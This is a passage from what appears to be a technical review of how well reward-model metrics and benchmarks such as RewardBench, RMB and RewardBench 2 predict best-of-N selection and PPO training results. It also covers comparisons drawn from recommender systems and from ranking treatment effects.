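Wen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of metrics. They trained ten reward models from one Llama-3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the comparisons for each model. They then treated each reward model's scores in turn as the true quality and the other nine models as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 pairings.

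The experiment used 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The Llama-3 model generated 1,280 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The researchers measured the quality of these selections by the recovery rate, calculated from averages over all prompts. They also trained the language model against each reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and measured the gain in the same way.

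Pairwise accuracy on the benchmark's own responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N results and 0.61 with the PPO results. The researchers also measured how well a team would do by simply choosing the most accurate reward model. In rankings of the nine models by results, the most accurate model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for a model chosen at random.

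In a second test, they sampled five responses per prompt and computed many metrics on the same data:

| Metric | Spearman correlation with best-of-N results | With PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Recovery rate of best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
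| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error predicted selection quality far worse than the other metrics. Using it to choose a reward model for best-of-N would have given a mean reciprocal rank of 0.36, barely better than choosing at random. The differences among the other metrics are too small to matter, since most of these correlations varied by 0.01 to 0.04 when the researchers resampled the responses. Even the recovery rate of best-of-5, which measures the outcome itself on a smaller scale, had no clear advantage. It may be noisier than pairwise accuracy because it depends on only one selected response per prompt, while pairwise accuracy uses all ten pairs.

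This experiment has two weaknesses. It uses another model's score as the true quality, and its reward models differ in an unusually simple way, by how many labels were flipped at random. If 80 in 100 annotators prefer a response, flipping 20 percent of the labels at random reduces that to 68, which weakens the preference without reversing it. Real reward models also have consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, which random flips don't create.

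Wen and colleagues therefore tested how well accuracy predicted best-of-N results in other sets of reward models. One set was built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another was trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor in the second set, possibly because those reward models were too similar. The researchers also used public reward models to pick from 32 responses to questions in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, and had GPT-4o grade the selected answers. More accurate reward models generally selected better answers, but models with similar accuracy could have noticeably different results.

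### Choosing the test responses

The choice of test responses affected the predictions more than the choice of ranking metric. Accuracy on RewardBench's own responses had a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results. When all the test responses came from a single language model, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.70, and it was lowest for the Llama-3 model whose responses the reward models would be selecting from. For real reward models, it still makes sense to test a scorer on the language model it will be used with, although this result seems to contradict that advice. The experiment's random label flips are unlikely to give a reward model a weakness specific to one language model's style, which is the kind of failure that Gui and colleagues found on programming problems.

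The quality of the test responses also affected how predictive a test was. Wen and colleagues ranked each prompt's responses by true quality and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and good responses with middling ones for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the language model further towards high-quality responses, so scoring mistakes among those matter more. This explanation is not entirely convincing for best-of-N, since picking one response from 1,280 is also strong selection. The scorers may instead have differed mainly in how often they gave a poor response the top score.

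More responses per prompt generally made accuracy a better predictor, even when the total number of responses was fixed and the test had fewer prompts as a result. The benefit shrank as the test set grew. Because labelling more responses per prompt can take more work, the researchers also simulated error-prone annotators and counted the comparisons they needed to sort the responses. For the same number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-N results, but when few comparisons were allowed, adding responses soon stopped helping. Extra responses gave no significant advantage in predicting PPO results.

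The prompts should resemble those the scorer will rank responses to. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. Rewording the prompts made little difference for best-of-N, but it weakened the predictions for PPO, and the effect grew as the researchers reworded more prompts.

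The PPO results were also less stable. In another experiment with the same reward models, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.67 when the researchers added a moderate penalty for moving away from the original language model. The 0.48 came from the same setting as the main experiment, where the correlation was 0.61, so differences of 0.1 between such correlations may mean little.

### Why equally accurate reward models differ

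Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply if a score were true quality plus an independent error, both Gaussian. They solved the equations numerically, but a standard identity gives the answer directly. If r is the correlation between score and true quality within a prompt, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 0.75 means that r is 0.71. In this model, r is also the expected recovery rate of best-of-N for any number of candidates, so a team would need only the accuracy to know how well a reward model selects.

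Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation both rise whenever r rises. When r is 0.71, for example, tau is 0.5 and Spearman's correlation is 0.69. All of these metrics would therefore put a set of reward models in the same order, which probably explains why they performed so similarly in the experiment.

Real scores depart from this model. The quality of the selected responses hardly fell as the number of candidates grew when the ground truth was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the other reward models when the ground truth was the model trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped. Some pairings from the two cases had similar accuracy but very different amounts of over-optimisation. Pairwise accuracy can miss the mistakes at the top of the ranking that cause such declines.

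### Squared error and calibration

Wen and colleagues did not include mean squared error (MSE) in their comparison, but their result for Pearson's correlation is indirect evidence about it. Suppose we multiply a prompt's scores by a positive constant and add another constant, choosing both to make the MSE as small as possible. If r is positive, the smallest MSE is

(variance of true quality) × (1 − r²)

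Pearson's correlation is closely related to squared error with differences of scale removed. When r is 0.71, for example, the error that remains after the best linear rescaling of the scores is about half the variance of true quality. Pearson's correlation predicted selection quality as well as the rank correlations did, which suggests that the main problem with squared error, at least for ordinary reward models, is the sensitivity to scale that Sriraman and Block criticize. Using the sizes of the scores does not seem to be a disadvantage in itself.

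Kim and colleagues provide a more direct test by reporting both Brier scores and best-of-64 accuracy for verifiers. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, their verifier that reads all the candidates together had roughly half the Brier score of a simple verifier that reads one answer at a time, but it raised best-of-64 accuracy only from 49.0 to 51.0 percent. Seeing how much the candidates agree may help the verifier predict which problems the language model can solve. That would improve its Brier score without helping it pick an answer.

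In another of their comparisons, all the metrics pointed the wrong way. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the AIME answers, and two verifiers scored them one at a time:

| Measure | Simple verifier | Single-answer version of the new verifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The second verifier's Brier score, 0.077, was also at least as good as the first's. The differences in AUC and calibration error are well within the variation between training runs, so the two verifiers looked about equally good, yet one selected much worse. AUC is a ranking metric, but here it was probably calculated across answers to different problems. If so, it partly measured whether the verifiers could recognise easy problems. The second verifier may also have made more mistakes among the answers it scored highest.

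Calibration error looks more useful in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which tested reward models on RewardBench 2. In most of that benchmark's tasks, a reward model picks the best of four responses, much as in best-of-4. The researchers converted the four scores into probabilities that each response was the best, and measured how well calibrated those probabilities were. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, although ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

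This may be consistent with the correlation of 0.17 that Wen and colleagues found. Suppose two reward models are both 90 percent confident in their choices on average, but one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their calibration errors are at least 0.1 and 0.3, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. This relationship can disappear if reward models also differ in confidence. Dividing the second model's scores by a suitable constant would lower its average confidence to 60 percent and could remove most of its calibration error, but the model would still choose the same responses.

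### Human votes on trained language models

Frick and colleagues tested metrics against human preferences instead of another model's scores. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has twelve metrics and covers twelve domains, including mathematics, code and several types of chat prompt. To check which metrics were useful, they trained a language model with each of nine well-known reward models and asked the public to vote on the results.

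The experiment started with 8,000 prompts and 16 Llama-3.1-8B responses to each. Each reward model ranked the responses. The researchers paired each model's top-ranked response with one from a randomly chosen rank, and trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena alongside three untrained ones and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

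This is a test of training rather than selection, because voters saw only new responses from the trained language models, never the ones the reward models had picked. It still tests scorers used for ranking, since the reward models' scores affected the training pairs only through their order. Each prompt had only 16 responses, so the test provides little evidence about large pools.

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, and give an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The scores they published for the nine reward models, together with tables in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, give these Pearson correlations with the Arena scores that summarise the votes:

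| Metric, averaged over all domains | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of responses with human votes | 0.71 |
| AUC on correct and incorrect answers | 0.63 |
| Best-of-N performance on the same answers | 0.59 |
| Kendall's tau on the ranking of 20 language models | 0.06 |
| Spearman's correlation on the same ranking | −0.05 |
| Brier score on the same ranking | −0.06 |

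The last three rows measure how closely a ranking of 20 language models, based on each reward model's choices, matches the public's ranking. They don't measure how well the reward model orders responses to a prompt. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the public's ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, at 57 percent. The language model trained with it scored slightly below the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Errors on single responses can average out over thousands of comparisons, but not when a program has to choose one response to one prompt.

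The near-zero figures are therefore not evidence against Kendall's tau or Spearman's correlation within prompts, which did well in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The Brier score in this table is also not a test of squared error on individual responses.

With only nine reward models, the correlations are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for accuracy's correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93, so the experiment cannot establish that accuracy is a better predictor than AUC. Leaving out the strongest reward model, Athene-RM-70B, would lower the correlation for accuracy to 0.55. The Arena scores ranged over only 44 points, and each had a margin of error of about 10 points.

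A reward model's accuracy in one of its weaker categories may be a more useful metric than its average accuracy across domains. When Frick and colleagues used the weaker category, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score rose to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Best-of-N can also exploit a weakness, but only on the prompts where it occurs.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results among these nine top models. The researchers chose the models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and small differences among high scorers are a poor guide to quality. The result therefore doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is generally a bad sign.

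The LMArena tables also report AUC and best-of-N performance for 14 reward models on five sets of questions with checkable answers. Ranking the models by average AUC gives almost the same order as ranking them by average best-of-N performance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Both measures come from the same pools of 32 responses, so the result shows that AUC can replace a best-of-N test on a given pool, but not that either measure predicts performance on new prompts or in larger pools.

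### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments have mostly found weaker correlations, though nearly all of them measure the results of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that most benchmarks still use accuracy and that how accuracy relates to the trained model's performance is still poorly understood.

One exception that covers selection is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks with their rankings by best-of-N results. The Spearman correlations were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO. The exact values suggest that the comparison covered only six reward models, too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero. For the best-of-N comparison with a correlation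 of 0.26, agreement measured by NDCG was 0.92, so a single high figure for a benchmark's predictive power needs checking against other measures.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the language models trained with them. A score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The reward models' accuracies were all between 73 and 76 percent, too close together to distinguish the models well. In best-of-N selection, bad reasoning does no harm on a prompt where the reward model still chooses correctly, but it may lead to wrong choices on other prompts.

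*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports the largest of these training experiments. The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and treated another reward model's scores as true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain even less well.

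Another version of accuracy ignores cases where a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but still scores the worse response below the language model's average. Training tends to make such responses less common anyway, so these mistakes do little harm. This version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, although its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

The idea only partly carries over to best-of-N. A response with a below-average score almost never wins in a large pool, so ranking one bad response above another in that range does no harm. But if the better response in the pair is the best in the pool, a below-average score means best-of-N will almost certainly miss it, and the modified accuracy would not count that as a mistake.

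## How are reward model benchmarks built, and do their scores carry over to selection?

Few teams run such experiments before they choose a reward model. Most look up its score on a public benchmark. That score depends on where the benchmark's prompts come from, which models write the candidate responses, how many candidates each prompt gets, how much those candidates differ in quality, and who or what labels the best one.

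### From pairs to lists

Lambert and other researchers released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the most widely used benchmark for reward models. It draws on existing datasets and covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a better and a worse response to one prompt, and the score is pairwise accuracy.

The two responses in a benchmark pair can differ in ways unrelated to quality. In RewardBench's mathematics items, a person wrote the correct solution and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions often skipped steps and averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), compared with 407 when GPT-4o wrote the same solutions out in full. A reward model can tell such pairs apart by style without checking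 any mathematics. Style differences help it much less in best-of-N selection, because one language model writes all the candidates.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) moved closer to best-of-N in *RMB*. They took about 3,200 real users' prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had 14 language models of widely varying ability answer them. GPT-4 listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. The researchers kept only pairs of responses whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, so that the test would not be too easy.

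Besides pairs, RMB has lists of one winner and at least two lower-rated responses. A scorer passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every other response, as it must in best-of-N. GPT-4o, used as an AI judge, got 82 percent of the helpfulness pairs right but only 64 percent of the lists. Some drop is inevitable because passing a list requires several correct comparisons. A scorer that gets each comparison right 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass 64 percent of lists with two losers and 51 percent of lists with three.

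Testing on lists instead of pairs can also change which scorer does better. On helpfulness pairs, Llama-3.1-8B, used as an AI judge, scored 68 percent and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 65 percent. On lists, the judge scored 37 percent and the reward model scored 47 percent. One likely reason is that the judge compares two responses at a time and can make a mistake in any of the comparisons between the winner and the losers. A reward model gives the winner a single score, and a score high enough to beat one loser will often beat the rest.

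To check whether RMB scores carry over, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick from five responses to questions in other benchmarks, then graded the picks by those benchmarks' own standards. The five responses came either from one language model or from five small models, one each. The researchers did not mix responses from large models because reward models tended to favour one particular model's responses. The reward models' ranking on RMB correlated positively with their ranking by the grades of their picks, and RMB's lists generally predicted that ranking better than its pairs did. RewardBench's ranking correlated poorly with it.

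### Four candidates and new prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) succeeds the original RewardBench and has 1,865 prompts. In most items, a scorer must pick the one good response out of four. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from WildChat users. The responses come mainly from a pool of 20 language models, because a reward model slightly favours text from the language model it was built on. The researchers found this bias by comparing how different reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts.

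Five of the six categories follow the four-response format, but they get their wrong responses and labels in different ways:

| Category | Where the wrong responses come from | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones | Two AI judges, which must agree |
| Precise instructions | Responses that break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
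| Mathematics | Ordinary mistakes | The models' majority answer, then a check by hand |
| Safety | Ordinary responses, and some from models with instructions to misbehave | An AI judge with written criteria, then a check by hand |
| Focus | Answers to a slightly altered question | The alteration itself |

For prompts with precise instructions, all four responses come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a clumsy response that follows the instruction might be compared with an excellent one that doesn't, and it would be unclear which should rank higher.

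Mistakes that models were asked to make were easier to spot than mistakes they made on their own. The factuality category was hardest when it included only the second kind, but the researchers kept both to have enough items. Best-of-N candidates normally contain only mistakes that models made on their own, so the factuality score may somewhat overstate how well a reward model spots mistakes in them.

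The sixth category has prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Best-of-N doesn't use the size of gaps, so a team that only ranks candidates can give this category less weight.

Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The drop alone doesn't show that the questions are harder, because RewardBench 2 has four candidates per question instead of two, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. One of the researchers' own reward models scored 84 percent on RewardBench and 69 percent on RewardBench 2. A scorer that gets each comparison between two candidates right 84 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would pick the best of four only 59 percent of the time, so the extra candidates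 alone could account for the whole drop.

### Selection and training with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models select responses. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, generated 16 responses to each question in seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and chat. Each reward model then picked one response per question. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

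The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many of the questions correctly that their 16 responses differed little in quality. The result therefore doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts selection among a strong model's responses, which differ less.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues published scores on several benchmarks for 17 reward models, including three they had deliberately spoiled by flipping preferences in the training data. Across all 17, best-of-16 results correlate at 0.95 with RewardBench scores and 0.92 with RewardBench 2 scores. Without the three spoiled models, these correlations fall to 0.43 and 0.66, but the correlation with accuracy on the human votes in PPE, Frick and colleagues' benchmark, is still 0.88.

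With only 14 reward models, many of them closely related, the differences between these benchmarks are uncertain. The fall helps explain why Zhou and colleagues, who compared well-known public reward models, found RewardBench a poor guide. A benchmark score can separate bad reward models from decent ones but be little help in identifying which decent one selects best.

The researchers also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of the 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. Four of the reward models show how differently selection and training can turn out (the last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful):

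| Language model the reward model started from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, less accurate version | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based one had the highest benchmark score and was the best at selecting candidates, but training with it barely improved the language model. The Tulu-based one was less accurate and much worse at selecting candidates, but training with it worked nearly as well as training with any of the others.

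Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. PPO worked well when the reward model and the language model came from the same line of development, and poorly otherwise. It worked poorly even across Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which share a base model and differ only in their later training. Training also went less well when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts.

In best-of-N, a difference in lineage between the reward model and the model that generated the responses did no visible harm. The three Llama-based reward models took the top three places, although Tulu generated all the responses. The researchers advise teams that use PPO to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model. A team that only selects among candidates can more safely use a leading reward model as it is.

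### Over-optimisation as a yardstick

Kim, Kang and colleagues argue against designing a benchmark around its correlation with downstream results. Those results depend on the method, so a benchmark that fits best-of-N may not fit PPO. They propose measuring over-optimisation instead. As N grows, they plot both the score and the true quality of the selected response against d, Gao and colleagues' measure of distance from the original language model. If g is the curve for the score and f is the curve for true quality, the degree of over-optimisation is

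γ = ∫ |f − g| dd / ∫ f dd

where both integrals run from no selection to the largest N. A γ of zero means that the score and true quality rise together all the way.

The researchers measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each. Reward models with a low γ tended to do well in both best-of-64 and PPO, and γ explained more than 70 percent of the variance in the PPO results. The link with best-of-64 on the same problems partly follows from how γ is defined, because f is the accuracy of the selected answers. A similar link on a second set of problems, from the Chinese college entrance exam, is better evidence.

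Measuring γ took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim, Kang and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs. These are the results for six of them when MetaMATH-Mistral-7B wrote the answers for measuring γ and correctness served as true quality:

| Correct solutions per problem | Wrong solutions per problem | Variance in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
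| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training, as in RewardBench | 3% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 21% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 92% |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 94% |
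| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 94% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the difference in style and taking wrong solutions from varied models. Adding more wrong solutions helped further, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding about using more responses per prompt. Three versions of the same wrong solution were much less useful than one wrong solution from a random model.

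The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting training results. One design explained about 90 percent of the variance in γ but only 74 percent of the variance in PPO results, while another explained more than 83 percent of the variance in PPO results. The researchers therefore recommend using γ to check a benchmark but warn against making it the goal.

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the same reward model came first in selection and near the bottom in training, which supports their premise. The experiments also suggest that a team that only ranks candidates could more simply use a benchmark checked against best-of-N and ignore the PPO results. Kim, Kang and colleagues themselves found that scores under the strict pass rule, which requires every correct solution to outscore every wrong one, correlated strongly with best-of-N results and less strongly with PPO results.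 For selection, γ still has the advantage of covering pools of up to 1,024 candidates.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks test abilities that RewardBench 2 leaves out. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a scorer's ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Language models wrote four responses to each task in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual, then wrote a prompt to suit each response, with three phrasings of the same meaning. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the much larger AI judge Qwen3-235B both picked the right response about 49 percent of the time. But the reward model put the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings in 58 percent of cases, compared with only 16 percent for the judge. This measure is stricter than best-of-N requires, because it counts a swap between third and fourth place as a failure.

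*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) tests how well scorers rank long research reports. On sets of four reports, the best AI judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, ranked all four correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet they were almost equally good at picking the best report, at 79 and 81 percent respectively. A team comparing these judges by full-ranking accuracy would see a large difference that hardly affects best-of-N selection. There were only 33 such sets, so each one changes a result by 3 percentage points.

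*Personalized RewardBench* pairs two good responses to a question, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. The most accurate scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 76 percent of the time. In the main test, the scorers saw no information about the user. They could still do better than chance because personal and general preferences overlap, and human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general. The benchmark may therefore measure general preferences as well as personalisation, which could contribute to its weak correlation with best-of-N results.

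In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose test pairs on which reward models disagree. They gathered five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. For every two reward models, they kept the ten pairs of responses on which the two disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which response in each pair was better. This took 450 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to label every pair. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 results, came last of the ten and agreed with Claude on only 25 percent of its pairs.

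Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate how well this reward model handles new cases. Their method may also be biased against it. Before measuring disagreement, they rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across all prompts. A reward model whose scores vary widely between prompts then has small gaps within each prompt, so the test pairs tend to be ones where the other model's gap is larger. Neither the variation between prompts nor the size of the gaps affects best-of-N selection. On RMGAP and DeepResearch RewardBench, the same Skywork model did better than several reward models that ranked above it in this test.

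### Label noise

All these scores assume that the labels are right. Zhou and colleagues had three people compare the responses in a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched the human choices on 75 percent of RMB's helpfulness pairs. RewardBench's labels did no better on its own helpfulness pairs. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a scorer with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

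e + a(1 − 2e)

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a perfect scorer would get 75 percent, and scorers with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would get 70 and 65 percent. The noise halves the difference between them, so the benchmark needs about four times as many items to detect it.

Real label errors are not simply random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with RMB's labels on 84 percent of the helpfulness pairs, which would be impossible if a quarter of the labels were wrong at random. Either AI judges share some of GPT-4's errors, or the labels are more accurate than the comparison with human annotators suggests, because the annotators also made mistakes or had unusual tastes.

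Removing doubtful labels can also make a benchmark less like best-of-N selection. RewardBench 2 discarded about 30 percent of the items in its factuality category because two AI judges disagreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded items probably included many of the close calls that a scorer faces in best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to pairs on which two large language models voted consistently, but this did not make RMB a better predictor of selection. They suspect that the weighting favoured easy pairs.

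Labels can also depend on criteria that the scorer isn't given. Liu and colleagues based their labels on detailed scoring guides for each research question, but the judges they tested had only the question and the reports. The researchers attributed 64 percent of the 52 wrong judgments they analysed to the judge using different criteria from the guide's. Some of those judgments might have been reasonable given the question alone.

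### Contamination

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because its training data contained the same prompts or responses. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores highest. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed closely for reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models. They suggest that some of these developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

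Another problem arises when a benchmark and the test of its predictive power use the same questions. A reward model that happens to be accurate on those questions will do well on both, so the correlation will exaggerate how well the benchmark predicts selection on new ones. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 common evaluations and removed any overlap. Kim, Kang and colleagues used the same 500 mathematics problems for their benchmark designs and for one of their two measures of selection, so the other measure, which uses exam problems, is a fairer test.

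New prompts protect a benchmark only until its designers publish them. Luo and colleagues rewrite prompts from existing benchmarks into new, more complex versions and can draw a fresh sample for each evaluation. A team can get similar protection by keeping a private set of its own users' prompts and labelling candidates from the language model it plans to use.

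## What have other fields that select by predicted score found?

Several other fields rank candidates by a predicted score, and some can measure every candidate's true value. Their experience shows when prediction error is a useful indicator of how well a scorer selects candidates.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much a user will value each item in a catalogue and shows the user the highest-scoring ones. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe GroupLens, an influential early system from 1994 that recommended news items. It treated recommendation as filling in a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and most of the ratings missing. An obvious test is to hide some known ratings and measure how far the predictions are from them. The Netflix Prize (2006 to 2009) used this test and offered a million dollars for a 10 percent cut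 in root mean squared error.

Researchers who study recommender systems now concentrate on the top-N task, in which the system produces a short ranked list. Castells and Jannach explain that predicting ratings on an absolute scale is no longer seen as the most relevant problem in practice. Most research now uses records of what people viewed or bought instead of star ratings. The value of a list can also depend on its variety, which errors on single items don't measure.

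A model can also lower its rating error in ways that cannot change anyone's list. If it learns that one user gives almost everything five stars and another gives three, its error falls, but each user's items stay in the same order. Similarly, in best-of-N, predicting a prompt's average score more accurately lowers the error without changing the order of that prompt's candidates.

The new metrics did not require new models, since a system can still sort items by predicted rating. Squared error also remains a standard training objective. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that ranking metrics are hard to optimise directly because they change in jumps, and that many models trained on squared error rank well. They also cite earlier evidence that rankings usually improve as squared error falls.

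Their own experiment mostly agrees. They trained seven versions of a simple recommender called EASE on each of three datasets, varying only the strength of a penalty on large weights. They then hid about half of each test user's choices and measured the squared error and Recall@50, which is roughly the share of hidden items that appear in the user's top 50. These are four of the seven versions on two datasets, Netflix and a music dataset called MSD:

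| Penalty | Netflix error | Netflix Recall@50 | MSD error | MSD Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.22 | 0.257 | 15.96 | 0.345 |
| 500 | 85.35 | 0.261 | 15.66 | 0.349 |
| 1,000 | 85.00 | 0.261 | 15.64 | 0.348 |
| 5,000 | 84.48 | 0.263 | 15.83 | 0.334 |

On Netflix, ranking the seven versions by error gave the same order as ranking them by recall. On MSD, the version with the largest penalty had a lower error than the version with the smallest penalty, but the worst recall of the seven. The Spearman correlation between low error and high recall on MSD was only 0.46. The versions barely differed in error on that dataset, with all seven within about 2 percent of each other.

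This squared error is also better suited to ranking than the one used in the Netflix Prize. It covers every item in the catalogue, not just those the user rated, with hidden choices labelled 1 and all other items 0. A model can lower it by separating the items a user will choose from the rest, which also improves the list.

### Deciding whom to treat

A shop may be able to afford to send discounts to only some customers, and a health service may have too few vaccines for everyone. Both want to rank people by treatment effect, the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. In *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects*, Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues (2024) therefore used 10,000 simulated customers with known effects, as well as data from real randomised trials.

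They tested six methods of estimating effects and trained each in three ways. One minimised squared error, one learned to order pairs of people, and one gave more weight to pairs whose order matters more to the whole list. To measure decision quality, they sorted people by predicted effect and added up the true effects of the first k people, for every possible budget k:

AUQC = Σ over k (total true effect of the top k people)

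AUQC stands for the area under the Qini curve. After rescaling, it is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, much like a recovery rate that covers every budget. The clearest results came from the Z-learner, a method that fits one model to outcomes adjusted so that their average equals the treatment effect:

| Training objective | Mean squared error | Kendall's tau | AUQC |
|---|---|---|---|
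| Squared error | 2.47 | 0.128 | 0.183 |
| Pairs | 2.87 | 0.101 | 0.137 |
| Whole list | 6.47 | 0.164 | 0.242 |

Training on the whole list more than doubled the error but raised decision quality by about a third. With another method, the same change raised the error more than twelvefold, but decision quality stayed about the same, with AUQC going from 0.054 to 0.058. Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that squared error is a poor predictor of AUQC. Among the models trained to rank, Kendall's tau had a correlation above 0.9 with AUQC, partly because both measures depend on the order of the same people.

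The evidence for training models to rank is weaker than the evidence for evaluating them by how well they rank. The whole-list objective had the highest AUQC in 16 of 30 combinations of method and dataset, and the other two objectives each had the highest in 7. Many of the differences were smaller than their standard errors.

The simulated results also partly support squared error. All three Z-learner models had errors below 7 and an AUQC of at least 0.137. The other fifteen models had errors of about 38 or more, and none had an AUQC above 0.061. The very large difference in error identified the best method, although the version with the lowest error was not the best version.

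### Large and small differences in error

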